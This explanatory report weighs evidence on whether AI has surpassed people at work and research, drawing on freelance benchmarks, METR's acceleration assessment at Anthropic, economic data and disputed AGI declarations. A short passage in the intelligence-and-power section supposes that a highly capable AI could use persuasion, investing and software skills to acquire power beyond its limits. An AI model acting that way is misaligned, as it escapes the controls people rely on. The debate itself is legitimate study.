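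The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that freelancers were paid to complete, such as animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs. The Decoder describes 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. People compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% less than a year later.

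OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on about 71% of GDPval tasks. The same model succeeded on 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects, so the gap between the two benchmarks is not mainly due to which models they tested.

The kind of work explains much of the difference. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which models can do by writing text and code. Many of the freelance projects require operating graphical software, looking at the result and fixing what looks wrong, so they expose the same weakness in vision as picture tests do. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, and a crude three-dimensional model that didn't match it.

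GDPval's tasks are also well specified, and a model gets one attempt at each, with no client changing the brief halfway through. A high score therefore shows that AI can do many well-defined pieces of professional work, but not that it can do the jobs they come from. The low score on freelance projects is equally limited evidence, because an agent might do 90% of an animation superbly and still fail if the client couldn't use the rest.

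The Remote Labor Index results also cast doubt on using human working time to measure difficulty, as METR does with its time horizons. Models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

Marking such work is hard. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its success rates for older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models correctly, but anyone who relied on its scores would have thought AI was much closer to replacing freelancers than it was.

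Benchmarks can also lose their human comparison as models improve. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models with each other on GDPval tasks and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, so it should win about 82% of its comparisons against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. No professional has a rating on this scale, so the ratings don't measure how far any model is ahead of people or behind them.

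### People and AI together

Even if AI alone does better than a professional alone, the professional may still improve what the AI produces. Genewein and colleagues would not call people obsolete until such help made virtually no difference. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

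Combining people with AI improved on the people's results when they were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. The losses were largest on tasks that required a decision, such as spotting fake reviews. The combinations did better on tasks that required creating something.

A person can know things that the AI doesn't and still make its results worse. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor overrules it in ten. In three of those ten cases the AI was wrong and the doctor corrects it, but in the other seven the AI was right, so the pair gets 86 cases right. If the doctor had overruled the AI only in the first three, the pair would have got 93. The doctor's knowledge could therefore add three correct cases, but an experiment that measured only the pair's result would suggest that it did harm.

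Newer work with language models has found similar problems. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who could use GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. Training physicians in when to trust the model might improve their scores, so this result doesn't show that they had nothing to contribute.

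People may also misjudge whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents are far better now, and the same experiment would probably come out differently. But it is still a good reason to be wary of professionals' own estimates of how much AI helps them, including those of people who build AI.

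### Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Three assessments from the autumn of 2026 tried to measure AI's contribution to AI research. The most thorough is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In September, Anthropic published its own estimate in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Google DeepMind reported its findings in October, and Decrypt described them in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

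| Assessment | What it measured | Who did the rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | How fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | An outside group with access to internal data and staff | About twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Share of its research and development that Claude led under human supervision | Anthropic's own models | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
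| Google DeepMind | Growth of an internal index of capability, and how often people had to help with code | The company | No significant speed-up, and people steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes |

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on their assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index of benchmark results have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

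METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the current acceleration in progress, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. Readers can check parts of the case for a speed-up but have to trust METR about the cause.

METR takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work. These conflicts of interest are modest compared with those of a company that rates itself. For example, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its progress, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the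 private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the acceleration may instead have come from training models to reason. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, and the company may simply have got the same benefit a year later. An earlier Epoch AI analysis supports part of this account. It found acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models.

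A better training method would raise the pace of progress, which would then hold steady. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, each improvement should help produce the next one sooner, and progress should keep accelerating. One year of noisy benchmark scores isn't enough to show which is happening, though METR may have seen better evidence in what Anthropic removed.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

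If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, and Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Models improve through better methods and more computing power. Suppose better methods contribute two units of progress a year and computing power contributes one. To double the total from three units to six with computing power's contribution unchanged, better methods must contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before.

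Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a common economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to

√(researchers' work × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, discovering methods 2.5 times as fast takes about six times as much work (2.5²), and Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. New discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is perhaps tenfold, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

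That agreement is only weak evidence. The figure of ten depends on several assumptions, and in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey partly because people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. Kwa (2026) instead uses the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have at least doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be.

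Anthropic's 26% is a different measure, the share of work that Claude leads. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the true speed-up could be much higher. But Anthropic's own models did the rating, and the freelance projects showed that an AI judge can badly overrate new models. If these ratings were too high by the same factor of 2.9, the share would be 9%, which would still be a large increase in six months.

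Google DeepMind's result may differ because its researchers really do get less help from AI. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, written before these assessments, guessed that DeepMind's models were substantially worse at coding and research than Anthropic's. DeepMind also attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and investment, which METR ruled out as the explanation at Anthropic. DeepMind's view may be changing. In late November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

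Even a tenfold speed-up would not show that AI was a better researcher than people. Computers made astronomers' calculations millions of times faster without becoming better astronomers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers see signs that it soon might. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) adds that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't yet prevented a doubling but could still limit progress later.

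### Why the economy reacts late

If AI had surpassed people at most work, economic statistics might show it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These figures reflect spending by people who expect AI to be valuable, and would be just as high if the data centres turned out to be useless. An increase in what people produce per hour with AI would be relevant evidence, but Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large".

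Other data give a similar impression. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks twelve indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and in May seven showed no evidence of it. In an S&P Global survey, the share of companies that said AI had reduced their staff was five percentage points higher than the share that said AI had increased it. That is a small net effect, and companies may blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway.

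Very capable AI could have only a weak effect on the economy. Suppose AI can do tasks that take up 10% of all working time, half of employers use it, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 40%. The economy would save 2% of its working time. Spread over five years, that is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations. Even if the AI did those tasks instantly and better than any human, the saving would be only 5% until more employers adopted it or it could do more kinds of task.

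Adoption takes time because companies have to reorganise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system may likewise need new rules on liability, new software and different staff before it can treat more patients.

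Economic statistics can also miss gains. If an agent does a $600 design project for $50, the client is better off, but recorded output falls unless statisticians recognise that the client got the same service for less. Productivity can also rise without any advance in machine intelligence, as it did with electric motors, so a boom would not prove that AI had surpassed human intelligence either.

### Intelligence and power

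Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people confuse intelligence with power, the ability to change one's environment. Humans have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago but are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. AI adds to that technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. They also argue that people can limit what a very capable system can do by controlling its access to money, machines and information.

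They also doubt that AI will be much better than people at most real work. A better chess player can calculate further ahead, but much of the error in forecasting an election comes from chance, which greater intelligence can't remove. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

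The forecasting results, where AI has roughly drawn level with the best people, don't yet contradict them. The persuasion experiments fit their view less well, since the AI beat experts by a wide margin at getting people to give money away. But the sums were under a pound and went to a good cause, so most donors probably didn't feel they were acting against their interests. Persuading people to hand over their savings would be a much harder test, but running it would be unethical.

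Critics reply that intelligence is a good way of getting power. A system that is better than people at persuading, investing and writing software can use those skills to get whatever it lacks. People may also give it power because it does the work well. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that adoption can be much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since professionals have begun to use chatbots without waiting for their institutions' approval. AI companies, for example, can use a new model for their own research the day it is ready, because they have no customers to convince and few rules to change.

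The two sides disagree mostly about how easily ability turns into influence, which matters a great deal for how dangerous AI is but less for whether it is smarter than people. A mediocre head of state has far more power than a brilliant prisoner. If a system could run any company better than its managers but the law prevented it from doing so, it would have surpassed them, but economic data would not show it.

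### The pattern to look for

The clearest sign that AI had surpassed people across all kinds of work would be that, in one occupation after another, people could no longer improve its results. Researchers could test this by giving the same projects to AI alone and to AI working with a professional who had practised deciding when to intervene. The professional's help would have to make no difference in any kind of work, because a high average could hide complete failure at one kind, such as audio editing.

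In AI research, a laboratory could give the same models and computing power to two groups, one with human researchers and one without, and compare their progress. If the group without people did at least as well over many projects, AI would have overtaken the researchers, not just sped up their work. Google DeepMind's engineers were still involved in 88% of code changes in October, which suggests that its systems were well short of this, although some of that involvement may reflect company policy.

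Economic data could later confirm that AI had surpassed people at work. Output per hour would rise unusually fast in many industries at once, including those that sell nothing to AI companies, and it would rise most in the firms that had handed over the most work to AI. Employers would also stop paying extra for human expertise, except in jobs where the law required a person or customers preferred one. Companies take years to reorganise, so these changes might not appear in the data until long after AI had become better at the work.

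## Declarations, expert opinion and surveys

Economic data may not show that AI has overtaken people at work until years after it happens. In the meantime, most people depend on what company leaders and researchers tell them. In September 2026, two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he said more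 vaguely that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the single big moment he had once expected.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) points out that he wrote this between mentioning the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips that had trained Astra and saying that 400,000 more were coming. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

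The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, noted that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. No result could therefore have shown either of them to be wrong. Elon Musk had been more specific a few days earlier. According to Huxiu, his standard was that by the end of 2027 AI should be able to do all work that doesn't involve physically changing the world, without help. People can check that in 2028, although they may disagree about what "all" covers.

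The AGI Society then compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. OpenAI had reported results on many recent benchmarks, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. ARC Prize had tested Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

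In the same week, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet examined the solution. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had found it and that Astra had then formalised and verified the proof. The society argues that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them, so the result was weak support for a claim about Astra.

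Gary Marcus objected to Huang's claim within hours, and later argued that the Riemann proof did not amount to AGI either. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus prefers a test he drew up with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, in which success at eight of ten tasks would count as strong evidence of generality. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* names three of the tasks: writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

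Hardly anyone could do all three, so a system that failed might still be as capable as an ordinary adult. One that passed would be well beyond that level. Forrester makes a similar complaint. Marcus had helped write the ten-ability definition of AGI, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard, but he then answered Huang with tasks that look more like tests of superintelligence.

### The argument in *Nature*

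The strongest published case that AI has reached the human level predates Astra. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist assume that people have general intelligence and ask what evidence persuades us of it (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026).

Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence for general intelligence, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best language models had already reached the first two. They don't require the third, because very few people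 reach it. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

They also criticise sceptics who keep predicting that AI will fail at tasks just beyond its current abilities. A set of reading notes, *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), quotes them as calling this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

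Critics object that this treats people and models alike as black boxes to be judged by their outputs, although engineers designed the models and know the principles they work on. This difference doesn't affect whether a model solved a given problem, but it matters when guessing what else the model can do. A model's abilities aren't correlated in the way a person's are, so evidence that would be ample for a person leaves much more untested in a model.

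Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. Two months later, *HumanSightBench* showed Astra failing to count matching rings. People could count them, and although none were reported to be eight-year-olds, Walsh's prediction was probably right. Chen and colleagues could answer that a blind person can't count the rings either, and nobody doubts that blind people are intelligent. This is a good answer to one failure, or to several with the same cause, but it would be weaker against failures in many unrelated abilities.

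Other critics define intelligence differently. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. It would be more compact than a person and have read far less, but would still learn and reason better. This is close to Chollet's definition, and someone who accepts it can agree with every score Chen and colleagues cite and still reject their conclusion.

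Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, goes further than Chen and colleagues. He tells Musser that AGI arrived with language models, which were general from the start even when they were barely articulate. The first chatbots were general but not superhuman, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. If he is right about what "AGI" means, it has been here since 2023 or earlier, and its arrival does not show whether AI has surpassed human intelligence.

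Standards have moved in both directions. Musser recalls that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary after each advance so that machines had still not crossed it, whereas the leading companies now try to remove it. Ben Goertzel and the other pioneers of AGI treated the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to something higher, while many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that the Turing test was bound to shift in this way because it measures what it takes to convince people.

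### A panel to decide

Microsoft and OpenAI once tried to settle the question by contract. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, and its rights depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide that until October 2025. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. The programmer Simon Willison cites a report that linked AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, a standard that a popular product could meet without being especially intelligent.

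Under the agreement of October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI said that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel had done so. Huxiu adds that Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Confirmation would therefore have benefited OpenAI and hurt Microsoft, which is a good reason to have an independent panel decide.

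The experts would still have needed a more precise definition than the charter's "most economically valuable work". GPT-5.2 did well on GDPval's tasks but badly on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so two honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts depending on which benchmark they used.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the procedure were unchanged, but in April they revised the contract. According to OpenAI's statement on the revision, its payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Directions on Microsoft (2026) takes this to mean that the "until AGI" condition is gone. The payments therefore did not depend on AGI when Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Asked in September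 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

### What the surveys asked

Surveys are useful because many people answer the same question. In August 2026, Anthropic polled its staff and the American public. Its report, *The AI expectations gap* (2026), found that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. But 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

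Since the groups saw the present similarly, most of that gap must come from different expectations for the next few years or different ideas of what counts as a Nobel-level discovery. Staff at an AI company see new models early, so they may know more about the trend. They also benefit if the company succeeds, and people who expect little from AI rarely apply to work there. The poll can't separate these explanations, but the forecasts can be checked in 2030.

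In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a more precisely defined milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

The word "every" makes such dates much later. If AI had an 80% chance of surpassing the professionals in each of ten occupations by 2035, and the chances were independent, it would have only an 11% chance of surpassing them in all ten. Assuming that the milestone arrives this century makes the dates earlier. If someone sees a 20% chance that it won't, their overall chance reaches 50% only in the year when their chance under that assumption reaches 62.5%. The panel also answered before AI refuted the Jacobian conjecture or proved the Riemann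 hypothesis, and might give earlier dates now.

These medians are compatible with Brockman's claim. Someone could believe both that Astra is AGI and that AI will not outdo good professionals in every office job until 2047.

The wording of a survey question can shift experts' forecasts even when the milestones look alike. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites survey results in which experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that met the first description could presumably do all the work in the second. Some respondents may have been thinking of slow adoption, but a 69-year difference is a reason not to read much into any single date.

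### Words and evidence

The same paper offers a way to separate disagreements about definitions from disagreements about facts. It takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and assesses it under five kinds of AGI definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The last column of this table adds results from 2026.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on 2024–2025 evidence | Later evidence |
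|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI | Higher scores on most tasks, with gaps such as counting objects in pictures |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided, for lack of data | The best agent completes 15.8% of freelance projects |
| Place on a scale of breadth and skill | Not AGI | Would need a new rating |
| Profile of human mental abilities | Not AGI | Much better reasoning, but most of GPT-5's missing points were for memory, vision and speed |
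| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not AGI | GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in about half as many actions as people |

The verdicts in the second column differ although the evidence is the same, so that part of the dispute is about definitions. The last row shows that evidence matters too. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private ARC puzzles. A year later, a supporter of the learning-based definition could reasonably argue for yes, although ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

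One researcher chose these definitions and did all the scoring, and others might sort them differently. The paper's main argument, that more evidence can't be counted on to end the dispute, is convincing while AI's abilities remain so uneven. The argument would matter much less for a system that met all five definitions.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. That premise is reasonable, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can show whether Astra has achieved AGI.

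### Who gains from each answer

When Brockman spoke, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $852 billion, and Walsh thinks the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Huang's company sells the chips used to train and run AI systems. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he conceded it was "sort of" here.

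People who deny that AGI has arrived also have interests. Marcus has a reputation as a sceptic and a public bet to defend. Goertzel, who told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, has spent decades on his own plans for AGI. Companies may also prefer a denial at times, as Microsoft would have under the October contract, or if a declaration brought regulation.

Others learn less from a claim when the speaker has an interest in making it, even if the claim is true. Suppose Huang would announce AGI with a probability of 90% if it had arrived and 60% if it hadn't. Someone who had put the chance that it had arrived at 50% should raise that only to 60% on hearing him. If Marcus would concede the point with a probability of 40% if AGI had arrived and 5% if it hadn't, his concession should raise the same person's estimate from 50% to 89%. These numbers are invented, but Huang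 is more willing than Marcus to say that AGI has arrived, and by September he had already announced it once that year.
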